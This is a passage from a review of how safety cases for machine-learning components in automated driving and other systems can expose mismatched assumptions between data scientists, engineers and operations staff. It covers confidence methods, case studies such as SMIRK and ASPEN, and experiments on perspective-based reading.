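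The project accepts a failure rate of 0.1% in any normal condition of use. Each group has its own view of the safety case.

| View | Statement | Unstated assumption | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientists | The detector missed pedestrians in 7% of test frames, all taken through a clean lens | Lenses are clean in use | Operations staff |
| Engineers | If misses are independent and the rate is 7%, braking fails in 0.034% of cases | Misses really are independent | Data scientists, using sequences of frames |
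| Operations staff | Garages clean the lenses once a week, and many are dirty by then | The detector can cope with a week's dirt | Data scientists |

Every statement in the second column is true, so a reviewer could check each view against its own evidence and approve all three. But the data scientists' view doesn't mention cleaning schedules, the operations view doesn't include miss rates, and the engineers' view doesn't mention lenses. As a result, nobody sees that whenever the lens is dirty, braking will fail at least eight times as often as the project allows.

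A simple consistency rule would catch the dirty lens. Whenever one view uses a figure from another, it must also include the conditions of the test, and these must cover the conditions that operations staff record in use. If T is the set of tested conditions and U is the set of conditions in use, the rule is

U ⊆ T.

Here T contains only "clean lens", while U contains both "clean lens" and "dirty lens", so the check fails. Software could run this check if the groups used the same terms.

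The rule would not reveal that misses occur together. To address this, the team needs a rule against multiplying miss rates from successive frames without evidence that the misses are independent. Better still, the data scientists could measure how often the detector misses three frames in a row and give the engineers that figure.

Each proposal could include the check on lenses, under certain conditions:

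- In AdvoCATE, an author could attach the clean lens to the 7% claim as an assumption, and a well-written query would then bring it into the engineers' view. Somebody would still have to compare it with the cleaning schedule.
- Sljivo and Gallina's algorithm would turn the clean lens into counter-evidence if the team had listed it as an assumption that can change during use. If the team had recorded it as a fixed setting, the algorithm would display it as context and not argue for it.
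- In Heyn and colleagues' grid, a route through the data view would lead to a clean lens and a route through the operating context to a dirty one. The team would notice the disagreement if it had created both routes.

All of these proposals depend on someone writing down the assumption that the lens is clean. The data scientists may not think of it, because every image they have worked with was taken through a clean lens.

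### Contracts with degrees of belief

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes giving a learned component a separate guarantee for each situation, such as fog at dawn, and updating these guarantees during operation. Ordinary contracts are a poor fit because they treat an assumption as either holding or failing, while evidence about learned components is seldom so definite and keeps arriving after release.

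They express each guarantee in subjective logic, a form of probability that keeps track of how much evidence supports an estimate. Three numbers, which add up to one, represent belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After r successes and s failures, using the standard starting values,

belief = r / (r + s + 2)
disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

Splitting the uncertainty equally between success and failure gives an expected success rate of (r + 1) / (r + s + 2). Herd and colleagues applied this to a neural network that detects people in a public collection of driving images.

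| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

Readers can learn almost nothing about fog from the overall figure, even though it looks precise. The 25% is a rough estimate, with an uncertainty of 0.083, because the foggy images contain only 22 people. Operations staff could keep the cars out of fog at dawn, and data scientists could collect more foggy images.

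Separate figures also matter for the three-frame calculation. If lenses are dirty 5% of the time, the average miss rate is 7.65%, and cubing it gives a failure rate of 0.045%. Cubing the clean-lens and dirty-lens rates separately and then taking their weighted average gives 0.073%. Using the average miss rate therefore understates the failure rate, even if misses are independent within each condition.

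CUBICS also allows for uncertainty about the current situation. If the system assigns a probability of 80% to fog and 20% to clear weather when it records a miss, it adds 0.8 of a miss to the count for fog and 0.2 to the count for clear weather. Errors in recognising the situation do the most harm where data are scarce. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned some clear-day results to the foggy images, even a few of these results noticeably inflated the estimate for fog.

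The method assumes that results within a situation are interchangeable, but misses may cluster, for example among people in dark clothing. It never discounts old evidence, so years of good results could conceal a recent decline. The number of situations also grows quickly, with ten conditions of three values each producing 59,049. A condition such as a dirty lens gets its own guarantee only if somebody thinks to include it. Herd and colleagues tested only one component at a time. They suggest that a perception component's guarantees could support a planning component's assumptions, which is where many mismatches arise, but they leave this for future work.

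*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) proposes a way to lower confidence in a safety claim faster when problems appear during operation. Its example is a detector of traffic cones at simulated roadworks, which found 2,334 cones in tests and missed 106. During operation, a monitor examines ten frames at a time and records a violation for each frame in which the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. Under ordinary updating, ten frames with five violations would lower the expected success rate only from 95.6% to 95.4%. Herd and Heinemann add a penalty, so belief in the claim drops immediately and recovers slowly.

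One proposal is to give different readers different outputs. Fleet operators would watch the trend and step in when disbelief passes a threshold. Regulators would receive periodic summaries with a record of how the operator dealt with violations, and engineers would use falling confidence to trigger retraining. These outputs are close to a set of views drawn from the same data. However, the simulator provides the position of every cone, which is information a real car does not have. The method also assumes that each group of ten frames is independent of the next, which is doubtful while the car is passing the same roadworks.

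### The dispute over confidence scores

In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) propose calculating confidence for the whole safety case. They assign values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty to each claim, assumption and piece of evidence in a GSN diagram, then combine them from the bottom up. In their example, belief that each step of reasoning is sound is set at 0.95, and belief in the top claim comes to only 0.86 even with complete belief in the evidence.

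They offer two ways to treat an assumption. A claim can carry the words "given this assumption" all the way to the top of the argument. Alternatively, the calculation can absorb the assumption by averaging over the cases where it holds and where it fails. In the three-frame example, an engineer who is 90% sure that misses are independent could report

0.9 × 0.034% + 0.1 × 7% ≈ 0.73%.

The 0.73% figure is a correct average, but neither possibility has a failure rate near it. A reader who sees only this figure can't tell that nearly all of it comes from doubt about independence, which the data scientists could settle with a test. A view for one group of readers is therefore much better if it keeps the independence assumption in words.

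*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2017) reviewed earlier methods for calculating such scores. Proponents usually supported a method with an example that gave a plausible answer, and rarely with a controlled experiment or a study of past systems. Graydon and Holloway showed that the methods could also give implausible answers. They concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether to deploy a critical system.

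The scores for whole arguments are still open to this objection. Herd and colleagues demonstrate their calculation on one small argument, with numbers they chose. They acknowledge that some of the formulas require independent evidence, and that real evidence often isn't independent, for instance when several measurements come from the same dataset. They also accept that few practitioners use such methods. Most of the practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed had a negative opinion of these methods.

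CUBICS withstands the criticism better because it estimates something measurable. Its developers first ran it on artificial data with known failure rates, and after 5,000 rounds its estimates were close to the true values in all eight situations. A team can also check an estimated detection rate against new images. No similar test exists for the claim that a safety case deserves a belief of 0.86.

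A defender could reply that the exact score matters less than how much it changes when the assumptions change. If doubling the doubt about one assumption changes the top score far more than doubling the doubt about another, the team learns which to investigate first. This use is reasonable, but it still needs roughly correct numbers for the reasoning steps.

### What does a context box mean?

GSN itself creates mismatched assumptions because readers can interpret its context symbol in different ways. Herd and colleagues point out that the notation leaves the scope and effect of context to expert judgement. Denney and Pai's diagrams use the symbol for at least three purposes: to refer to a document (the hazard analysis for the Swift aircraft), to define acceptable performance in avoiding other aircraft, and to state the condition that radar has detected no intruding aircraft. Sljivo and Gallina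 use context boxes for fixed settings that need no supporting argument.

A context box with the words "lens condition: clean" could therefore describe the test images, define a term or restrict the claim. A data scientist might write it to describe the test and an engineer might read it as a fact about the car, so neither would think to ask the operations staff about it.

This ambiguity is a particular problem for software that generates views, because the software can't distinguish a definition from a restriction by its symbol. Leaving out a definition may confuse a reader, but leaving out a restriction changes what the claim means. Authors can avoid the problem by using the assumption symbol for anything that might turn out to be false. They can also put the condition in the claim, as in "With a clean lens, the detector misses pedestrians in 7% of frames."

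### Less to read, but more to miss

The practitioners whom Cheng and colleagues interviewed considered size the greatest difficulty with safety cases. Views reduce it, and they can also make ownership clearer. If the data scientists own the 7% figure and its conditions, an engineer knows whom to ask about them. One developer told Heyn and colleagues that connecting the operating context with the data plan early had saved money by reducing the need to create data in a laboratory. Two said the framework made design decisions easier to trace. These are the opinions of four people who had worked on the same research project as the framework's authors, so they show that the idea is usable but not that it prevents failures.

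The main argument against views is that people sometimes notice a problem in a part of the document that nobody would have selected for them. An operations worker who came across "clean lens" in the full safety case would recognise the error immediately, but would not see it in a view limited to cleaning and maintenance. Clear ownership of each part can make this worse if everyone assumes that checking the other parts is somebody else's job.

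Upkeep depends on how the team makes the views. If it writes three separate documents, it must correct all three when a miss rate changes, and someone will eventually forget one. Generated views avoid this, but the links between views also need upkeep. Heyn and colleagues' project used 14 concerns, which makes 91 possible pairs at each level of detail. Most pairs will not need a link, but the team must decide which ones do.

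On balance, the strongest proposal is a single shared argument with generated views that always include the assumptions attached higher up. It removes the duplicated text and the most obvious way of hiding an assumption, but it adds a few boxes. It is harder to arrange between separate organisations because they may be unwilling to share one argument. Its advantage over giving everyone the whole safety case is also unproven, since none of these proposals includes a comparison between people who read a view and people who read everything.

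Dividing the case by profession may also be the wrong choice if the aim is to prevent mismatches. Data scientists and operations staff already understand their own work. They need to see how their work connects, for example on a page that lists the test conditions beside the conditions on the road.

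## Case studies of teams that used these structures

The designers of most of these structures tried them out on small examples of their own. SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, is an exception. Borg and colleagues believe they were the first outsiders to apply AMLAS in full, although its inventors gave them a workshop. The two-year project involved a research institute and several engineering companies, some of which had worked together since 2016.

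### SMIRK: 34 artefacts for one component

AMLAS prescribes 34 artefacts, which include data and software as well as documents. SMIRK's developers produced and published all of them, including 185 GB of images.

| Kind of artefact | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Argument patterns | 6 | One for each stage of AMLAS |
| Completed arguments | 6 | The same patterns, filled in for SMIRK |
| Descriptions and requirements | 8 | Operating environment; data requirements; test scenarios |
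| Datasets and the trained model | 4 | Images reserved for the final verification |
| Logs | 4 | How the team generated the data; known faulty behaviour |
| Results of reviews and tests | 6 | Verification results; integration tests |

The team formally inspected two of the main documents, the system requirements and the data specification. Each reviewer read the whole document alone, looking for problems from a perspective that matched their expertise, and the group met two weeks later to compare findings. After the first inspection, the team added two requirements: the component must recognise pedestrians of any size and of any appearance.

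The reviewers' separate lists also helped the team to estimate how many problems remained. In the simplest version of this technique, called capture–recapture, one reviewer finds a problems, another finds b, and c of them are the same. The estimated total is

N = a × b / c.

In an invented example, two reviewers find 12 and 10 problems and share 6, so the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 remain. The formula assumes that the reviewers search independently for the same kinds of problem. If one concentrates on data and the other on braking, they will share fewer findings, and the estimate will be too high.

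### A check that rejected a construction worker

The team generated its images with eight simulated people, each of whom walked or ran through the same 616 scenarios. It trained the detector on three of them, used two for internal tests and kept three (a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker) for the final verification. Engineers who had not developed the model carried out that verification.

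SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images uses a second neural network, an autoencoder, which compresses the part of the image around a detected object and then tries to rebuild it. The network rebuilds things that resemble its training data well and other things badly. The error is

error = Σ (x − x′)² / n,

where x is an original pixel value, x′ is the rebuilt value and n is the number of values. If the error exceeds 0.004, SMIRK does not brake and leaves the decision to the driver. It also ignores that object from then on, whatever later images contain.

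The table gives the verification results with and without this check.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% in the requirements, 3% in the test results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

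Without the check, the detector raised too many false alarms. The check removed 307 of them but added 2,762 misses, or about nine misses for each false alarm removed. The team's hazard ratings partly support this trade-off, since a driver can respond to a missed pedestrian but not to sudden braking. However, some of the false alarms were real children whom the detector had found but located imprecisely.

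The construction worker accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses, all of which occurred within 50 m. About a third of the images at that distance should show the worker, because all three people went through the same scenarios. By this rough calculation, SMIRK missed the worker in more than 8% of the worker's images within 50 m, which is above the 7% limit that the average satisfied. Borg and colleagues did not calculate a separate rate for the worker at that distance, but they did for children, whom they considered the hardest group, and found only 0.81%.

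The operating domain explicitly included road workers, but the training data contained none. When the team set the check's threshold, its only examples of unfamiliar objects were cylinders. The team could therefore have foreseen that the check would reject a worker, and the requirement about appearance gave them a reason to look for this. The tests of the whole brake didn't reveal the problem. Four of the main scenarios used the construction worker, and the car braked immediately in each.

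The last row of the table shows an inconsistency in the safety case. The written requirement allows 1% of sequences to contain two or more misses, but the test results use a limit of 3%. SMIRK's 2.3% is within the 3% limit but not the 1% limit, yet the verifiers concluded that SMIRK met every requirement. The formal inspections took place before these tests, so the reviewers could not have compared the two limits. A simple check that each limit is the same wherever it appears would have caught the difference.

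The same row supports the earlier warning against multiplying miss rates. With the check, SMIRK missed pedestrians in about 1.9% of images within 80 m. If those misses were independent, roughly 0.35% of five-image sequences would contain two or more. The actual share was more than six times as high.

### How far SMIRK's claim extends

SMIRK's operating domain is a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed. The car travels at no more than 70 km/h. The domain also excludes dirt on the sensors, so the safety case does not cover dirty lenses. Borg and colleagues chose these ideal conditions to make a complete safety case manageable, and they warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

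Testing in a simulator narrows the claim further, because only scripted objects appear there. Apart from pedestrians, these were five basic shapes, such as cones and cubes, whereas a camera on a real road also records signs, animals and parked cars that nobody planned for. The check rejected all the shapes in the tests, but this is weak evidence that it would reject a deer. The team also gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and every shape a simpler one, and acknowledges that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. This leaves the assumption that the radar detects every pedestrian largely untested.

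In the 25 main scenarios with a pedestrian, the car always braked as soon as the predicted collision was less than four seconds away. It still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian started 20 m away and ran towards the car, which had slowed only from 16 m/s to 15.99 m/s when it hit them. The test passed because the requirement was to start braking. Someone who reads only "all tests passed" could easily assume that the car had avoided every collision.

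Borg and colleagues expect the requirements to carry over to a real vehicle but think the work on data and deployment would change considerably. Knowledge from operations staff matters most in those stages, and a project run in a simulator has no garages or fleet managers to learn from.

### Words and names that caused trouble

The SMIRK team spent substantial time agreeing on what its measurements meant. The tests compare the detector's rectangle around each pedestrian with the correct one:

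overlap score = area shared by both rectangles / total area they cover.

A rectangle that scores below 0.5 counts as a false positive, even if it contains a real person. Newcomers found this hard to accept, and an engineer might reasonably consider it correct to brake for that person. The team therefore used "false positive" only for the model and "ghost braking" for the car.

Choosing among trained models raised a similar difficulty. The software's default score gave 90% of its weight to an average that included overlap thresholds as strict as 0.95. The team replaced this score with a single measure at a threshold of 0.5, which was easier to explain. A data scientist who accepts the default is deciding how much a precise rectangle matters compared with finding the pedestrian at all, perhaps without telling the safety engineers.

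Liability was harder to resolve because the companies were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest legal responsibility. The team therefore largely removed the record of which partner contributed what. This made publication possible but obscured the ownership that separate views and modules are meant to make clear.

### ASPEN: four parties edit one argument

*Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (Kuramitsu, 2015) describes an assurance case that recorded who wrote each claim. The case covered ASPEN, a website where university students in Japan wrote and submitted programming exercises. ASPEN had no learned component, and the case concerned reliability, privacy and the safekeeping of students' work rather than physical harm. The example is useful here because people with competing interests argued in the same document.

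Four parties took part. Kuramitsu owned the system, a programmer at a software company developed it, and an engineer at another company ran it. An instructor from a different institution represented the users. Kuramitsu calls the engineer "the operator", but the engineer was operations staff in this report's terms.

All four participants could revise a shared GSN diagram and attach objections to one another's claims. If nobody objected to a claim, it counted as approved by everyone, and everyone shared some responsibility if it proved wrong. Kuramitsu intended this rule to replace some of the pressure a regulator would exert. To make criticism easier, the participants called their objections "risks" instead of rebuttals.

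The diagram grew from 4 elements to 134 over 40 revisions. Before the service opened, the operations engineer made nine objections to the developer's claims. For example, the developer claimed that students' programs would never be lost, citing their storage in a version-control repository. The engineer pointed out that a disk could fail and that there were no backups. There was no time to redesign the storage, so the engineer, who had learned of the weakness through the shared argument, agreed to reduce the risk while running the service.

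The operations engineer often asked for more evidence than the developer could supply, and the owner had to mediate. Kuramitsu doubts that the two would have agreed without that mediation. Much of the developer's evidence was other people's experience reports from the internet, and some claims had no evidence.

The review of the operations engineer's own claims was much less thorough than the development review, with two revisions compared to ten. The instructor asked for a help desk but otherwise trusted the engineer's expertise.

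### An assumption that everyone could read

The server later went down in the middle of a class. The operations engineer suspected a software bug, and the developer found bugs that might have been related. It took the engineer three weeks to discover that the server had gone down because traffic rose faster than the service could add servers. The assurance case included the claim that the service could expand to meet rising traffic, but nobody had objected to that claim or tested it with real traffic.

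The assumptions at the top of the diagram contained a more basic error. They described 100 students submitting work from home, with an estimated maximum of five using the system at once. A class of 40 was well below 100, but all 40 students used the system at the same time.

This fits the definition of mismatch that Lewis and colleagues used in their interviews. The instructor presumably knew that a whole class might log in together, and the operations engineer knew that the estimate was five. Both could read the assumption. A published extract from the diagram includes the objection that traffic might exceed five users, although it is unclear whether someone added it before or after the failure. The evidence beside it is a traffic-monitoring tool, which can detect an overload but doesn't add servers.

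After the failure, the operations engineer asked the instructor to stop students from logging in at the same time. The instructor refused and asked for the additional servers promised in the assurance case. The service eventually received extra capacity for classes. The written claim had not prevented the failure, but it gave the instructor something specific to demand.

ASPEN weakens the argument that everyone should just read the whole case. The instructor had access to all of it but missed the one assumption that an instructor was best placed to correct. The phrase "five simultaneous users" may have meant little to someone who did not run servers. A view for instructors could have presented it as the question "Will a whole class ever log in at once?" That view would have needed to include an assumption from the top of the diagram as well as the claims about teaching.

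Kuramitsu treats the growing number of elements as a sign that the case improved. This is doubtful, because one of the elements was the untested claim about adding servers. Kuramitsu acknowledges that a single case cannot establish whether the service became more dependable. Kuramitsu also owned the system and invented the method, and so was not a neutral observer.

### PerSpecML: a common list of questions

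PerSpecML is meant to draw out assumptions earlier, before a team has anything to test. It produces requirements, not a safety argument. *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* describes 59 concerns grouped into five perspectives. The questions in the table are invented to show how the method might apply to an emergency brake.

| Perspective | Example of a concern | Possible question |
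|---|---|---|
| System objectives | Trade-offs | How many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed pedestrian? |
| User experience | Forcefulness, or how strongly the system imposes the model's output | Does the car warn the driver or brake by itself? |
| Infrastructure | Monitoring | Who receives the images when the car misses a pedestrian? |
| Model | Time to produce an output | How quickly must the model process an image? |
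| Data | Completeness | Do the images include those from a dirty lens? |

A requirements engineer using PerSpecML works through its list of concerns with the people it recommends for each task. They decide which concerns apply, write a requirement for each and rate it as desirable, important or essential. A diagram links related concerns, such as updating a model and collecting feedback from users, so a data scientist can see which decisions depend on someone else's work. The recommended roles are business owners, domain experts, designers, engineers and data scientists, but there is no separate role for operations staff.

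The researchers evaluated successive versions in three settings in Brazil.

| Setting | Participants | Task | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two courses | 53 professionals at a logistics company and 15 graduate students | Specify a system that sorts bank customers into good and bad payers | Averages out of 4: usefulness 3.7, intention to use 3.3, ease of use 3.1 |
| A research and development group | 6 practitioners | Discuss specifications of two finished projects for an oil company | Most agreed fully that it was useful and easy to use; two had reservations about its usefulness |
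| An e-commerce company | 14 practitioners, 11 of them novices | Specify two new systems in workshops | 13 strongly agreed that it was useful and 12 that it was easy to use; 10 were willing to use it in future |

One finished project predicts when smells from a refinery will cause complaints, and the other monitors refinery flames through cameras. The researchers wrote the specifications for both themselves, with help from each project's product owner. The two new systems sorted products into categories and recommended products to customers. None of the systems was an obvious candidate for a safety case.

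All three evaluations measured opinions. None had a comparison group, and none counted mismatches, failures or errors in the specifications. Ratings for ease of use were higher in the last evaluation than in the courses, but the participants, the task and the method had all changed by then. The researchers also attended the workshops to help.

Some individual comments are more informative than the scores. One data scientist on the flame project said that PerSpecML would have led the team to consider forcefulness early, instead of only during validation. The method might have caught this, but the specification was written after the project had ended. Two experienced practitioners preferred PerSpecML to the simpler template their company already used, though one of them doubted that the workshop's specifications were clear enough without further work.

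The evaluations also revealed gaps in the method. The version that the course participants used had no separate concern for monitoring a model in operation, which was the subject of the most frequent gap in the interviews by Lewis and colleagues. The researchers added one after a participant pointed out the omission. They added the decline of a model's accuracy over time only after the final evaluation. A team using an early version could have considered every item on the list and still overlooked both concerns.

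Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski (2025), in *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements*, propose combining PerSpecML, which by then listed 60 concerns, with a more formal set of requirements documents. They plan to reconsider the list for generative AI and to treat regulators as participants. Their example, a system that screens job applications, is only an illustration, and they call for continuous evaluation in practical settings.

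### When passengers can give instructions

A new kind of learned component can require changes to both the safety argument and the list of concerns. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS for components that learn by trial and error. Its example is a vehicle that must reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and spend as little time as possible in unsafe zones.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers cars driven by a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which combines camera images with instructions in ordinary language and produces driving actions, often with an explanation in words. The case study is SimLingo, a VLA model that drives in the CARLA simulator. A passenger might tell such a car to reverse when someone is behind it, or to accelerate towards a yellow light.

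An ordinary hazard analysis lists ways a system could malfunction and rates how severe, likely and controllable the results would be. Yu and colleagues applied this to nine driving situations, including overtaking, changing lanes and reversing, and considered what a dangerous instruction could cause in each. They then added "safe events", which have no risk rating and describe what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction.

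The two halves of this analysis led to two argument patterns, one for the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for the claim that it accepts suitable ones. The second claim is needed because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first but ignore a passenger who had seen a child and shouted "stop". Yu and colleagues instead justify the second claim by saying that SimLingo must reach its destination without collecting too many penalty points. That reason comes from the simulator's scoring system, so a safety case for a real car would need a different one.

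The patterns still leave the team with the hardest judgement, which is whether an instruction is safe in its context. An instruction to turn left may be safe at an empty junction and dangerous a few seconds later, when another car approaches. Yu and colleagues conclude that someone must explicitly label instructions as safe or dangerous in context. Labelling a pedestrian in an image is much easier, because the answer does not depend on what other road users do next.

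The new input may also lead engineers to assume that passengers will give sensible instructions, while passengers take less care over what they ask because they assume the car will refuse anything dangerous. Testing each pattern separately would not reveal how passengers behave once they know the car can refuse.

The published safety case is partial. According to its context boxes, SimLingo runs in the simulator, uses a camera as its sensor and meets vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. The point about random behavior could describe the tests or limit the claim, an ambiguity of GSN context boxes that Herd and colleagues also identified. The difference matters because real pedestrians react to the car. Yu and colleagues leave three problems for later work: ambiguous instructions, deliberately misleading instructions, and mismatches between language and images. They applied the method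 themselves, so their study does not show whether an independent team could use it.

### What the studies recorded about cost and failure

These case studies show that people can build and use the structures, and they identify some practical difficulties, but they contain much less information about the time and money required. SMIRK's two years include building the brake, so they don't show how long its safety case took. ASPEN's participants needed only about an hour's training in GSN, and Kuramitsu found that evidence was the most expensive part. The developer had run many functional tests, but they did not address the claims about reliability and data loss, and neither company wanted to spend more to produce evidence that did.

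| Case | Who used the structure | Failures in real use | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIRK | Its developers | Not possible; simulator only | None |
| ASPEN | Owner, developer, operations engineer and instructor | Several, including the server failure in class | None |
| PerSpecML | Course participants, researchers and company teams | Not counted | None |
| SimLingo | The researchers who designed the patterns | Not possible; simulator only | None |

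Of the four studies, only ASPEN followed a system into use and reported what went wrong, including a failure in service. The lack of reported failures in the other three is therefore no evidence that their structures worked better. Even for ASPEN, nobody knows how many failures the operations engineer's nine objections prevented, because there was no similar service without those objections to compare it with.

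A comparison can be smaller than a whole project. The 68 people in the PerSpecML courses all specified the same loan system. If half of them had used a simpler template, the researchers could have counted how many important requirements each half missed.

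## Controlled experiments on separate perspectives and explicit assumptions

Researchers who study software inspection have run comparisons of this smaller kind since the 1990s. They give readers a document with known errors, vary the reading method and count the errors the readers find. None of the experiments described here compared a single safety case with separate views of it or used documents about a learned component, so they do not directly test whether views reduce mismatched assumptions.

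These experiments are still the closest evidence, because they test two ideas behind the proposals. One is that people who read on behalf of different roles notice different problems. The other is that reviewers find more errors when someone has written out a text's unstated assumptions.

### How perspective-based reading works

In perspective-based reading, each reviewer takes a role and uses the document to carry out a task. Basili, Green and colleagues used three roles in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (1996). The tester devises tests for every requirement, the designer sketches a design, and the user writes a user manual. Each also answers questions while working. The tester asks, for example, whether another requirement would lead to a similar test with a contradictory result, and whether the people building the system could interpret the requirement differently.

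The work can expose gaps that a passive reader would miss. For example, someone who has to test a 7% limit on missed pedestrians must choose a light level and decide whether to test with a clean lens, and will notice if the requirement mentions neither.

Every reviewer still receives the whole document. Perspective-based reading therefore divides the work of checking, while generated views divide the text.

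### Better teams or better readers?

Basili and colleagues tested the method on software developers who worked for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, 12 in a pilot in 1994 and 14 in the main run in 1995. On the first day, the developers reviewed two requirements documents in their usual way. Two days later, they learned one of the three perspectives and applied it to two other documents. One pair of documents described a cash machine and a parking garage, with 29 and 27 planted errors. The other pair came from NASA's own flight software and had 15 errors each. The graders did not know which method a reviewer had used.

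The developers worked alone. The researchers then formed every possible three-person team on paper by pooling its members' findings.

| Run and documents | Individuals, usual method | Individuals, perspectives | Teams, usual method | Teams, perspectives | p-value for teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, general | 20.6% | 24.9% | 44.3% | 52.9% | 0.066 |
| Pilot, NASA | 13.6% | 13.4% | 30.1% | 31.3% | 0.43 |
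| Main run, general | 24.6% | 32.1% | 48.2% | 62.4% | 0.0007 |
| Main run, NASA | 47.2% | 51.2% | 79.3% | 85.3% | 0.039 |

The p-value is the chance of an advantage at least this large if the method made no difference. To calculate it, the researchers reassigned the developers between the two halves of the experiment in every possible way. For the general documents in the main run, the real assignment gave the second-largest advantage of the 3,003 possible assignments.

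All the developers used their usual method first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Basili and colleagues chose this order because people who have just learned a perspective can't easily put it aside. No group used its usual method on both days, so they couldn't measure how much people improve through practice alone.

The gains were smaller on NASA's own documents. Several developers were tempted to return to old habits with familiar material, and one said, "I reverted to what I normally do." Data scientists who review a safety argument about their own model may be tempted in the same way.

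A team can improve because each member finds more errors or because the members' findings overlap less. Only a reduction in overlap requires them to have different perspectives. If three people each find a share p of the errors, independently of one another, together they find

1 − (1 − p)³.

For the general documents in the main run, the share of errors that individuals found rose from 24.6% to 32.1%. By this formula, that alone would raise a team's share from 57% to 69%, a gain of about 12 percentage points, compared with the actual gain of 14. The formula overestimates both levels because some errors are easy and others hard for everyone, but the comparison suggests that most of the gain came from better individual reading.

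Other conditions may matter more than the reading method. Individuals using their usual method found 13.6% of the errors in NASA's documents in the pilot and 47.2% in the main run. Before the main run, the researchers had shortened those documents, added a training session for them and moved the work from the developers' desks to a classroom. The two runs had different participants, so it is unclear which change helped, but no change of perspective had an effect nearly as large.

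### Did the perspectives find different errors?

In *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000) tested the main assumption behind the method. They divided 30 fourth-year students at Lund University in Sweden equally among the three perspectives. Each student received training and instructions for one perspective, then read either the cash-machine or the parking-garage document. All three groups had detailed instructions, so only the perspective varied.

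The three perspectives did not differ significantly in the share of errors found (p = 0.46) or in errors found per hour (p = 0.49). They also did not differ significantly in which errors they found (p = 0.65 for the cash machine and 0.91 for the parking garage). Together, the students found 24 errors in each document, and readers from all three perspectives found 10 of those.

Regnell and colleagues also published a list of who found which error, from which one can calculate how teams would have performed. Five students from each perspective read each document. If u of the users, t of the testers and d of the designers found a particular error, a team with one reader from each perspective finds it with probability

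1 − (1 − u/5)(1 − t/5)(1 − d/5).

By this calculation, mixed teams find an average of 14.3 of the 30 errors in the parking-garage document, the same as teams of three readers who share a perspective.

The cash-machine data are less reliable. The list shows no findings for one student in the user role, although according to another table that student found 13 errors, more than anyone else in the experiment. Without that student, mixed teams find an average of 15.4 of the 29 errors and teams with a shared perspective find 15.0. The published test of which errors the perspectives found in this document also omits those 13 findings.

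A lack of significant differences does not prove that the perspectives are the same. Regnell and colleagues concluded from a simulation that 30 readers were enough to detect relatively small differences. But in that simulation, the test was reliable in all cases only when readers were over 30 percentage points more likely to find errors suited to their perspective than other errors. When detection rates were low, a gap of just over 20 points was enough. The students found about 25% of the errors on average, so even 20 points is a large gap, and the test could have missed a smaller but useful difference.

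The students also had very little industrial experience. A student in the role of tester knew little more about testing than one in the role of designer.

### Comparisons with a checklist

The largest positive results come from Bosch Telecom in Germany. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, trained 60 professional developers in three runs of 20. The developers inspected code in pairs. With the checklist, both members answered the same 27 questions, such as whether the code declares every variable before using it. With perspective-based reading, one member worked out what each function did and compared that with its specification, while the other devised test cases and traced them through the code by hand.

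Every team used both methods, on different code. In each run, half the developers started with the checklist and half with a perspective, so practice should not have favoured either method overall. In this respect, the design is better than NASA's.

Laitenberger and colleagues report effect sizes, which divide the difference between the averages by a measure of how much the results vary.

| Run | Teams | Published effect size | Conventional effect size | Approximate gain in errors found |
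|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 1.46 | 0.79 | 13 percentage points |
| Second | 10 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 9 percentage points |
| Third | 10 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 15 percentage points |

The published effect sizes average 1.08. They account for the same teams using both methods, which increases the effect size when teams that do well with one method also do well with the other. The conventional effect sizes average about 0.76 and are easier to compare with those from other experiments. The last column is calculated from the published effect sizes and spreads.

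The second run was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.10). The paper gives a combined p-value of 0.000016 for the three runs, but this appears to be a mistake. The formula it describes has six degrees of freedom and gives about 0.001, which is still strong evidence of a difference.

Developers using perspectives also spent less time per error found. In the first run, individual developers spent 146 minutes reading with a perspective and 115 with the checklist, but the teams using perspectives found enough additional errors that their time per error was still lower. Their team meetings also took less time per error in all three runs. Laitenberger and colleagues suggest that people who had worked through the code could explain its problems more easily.

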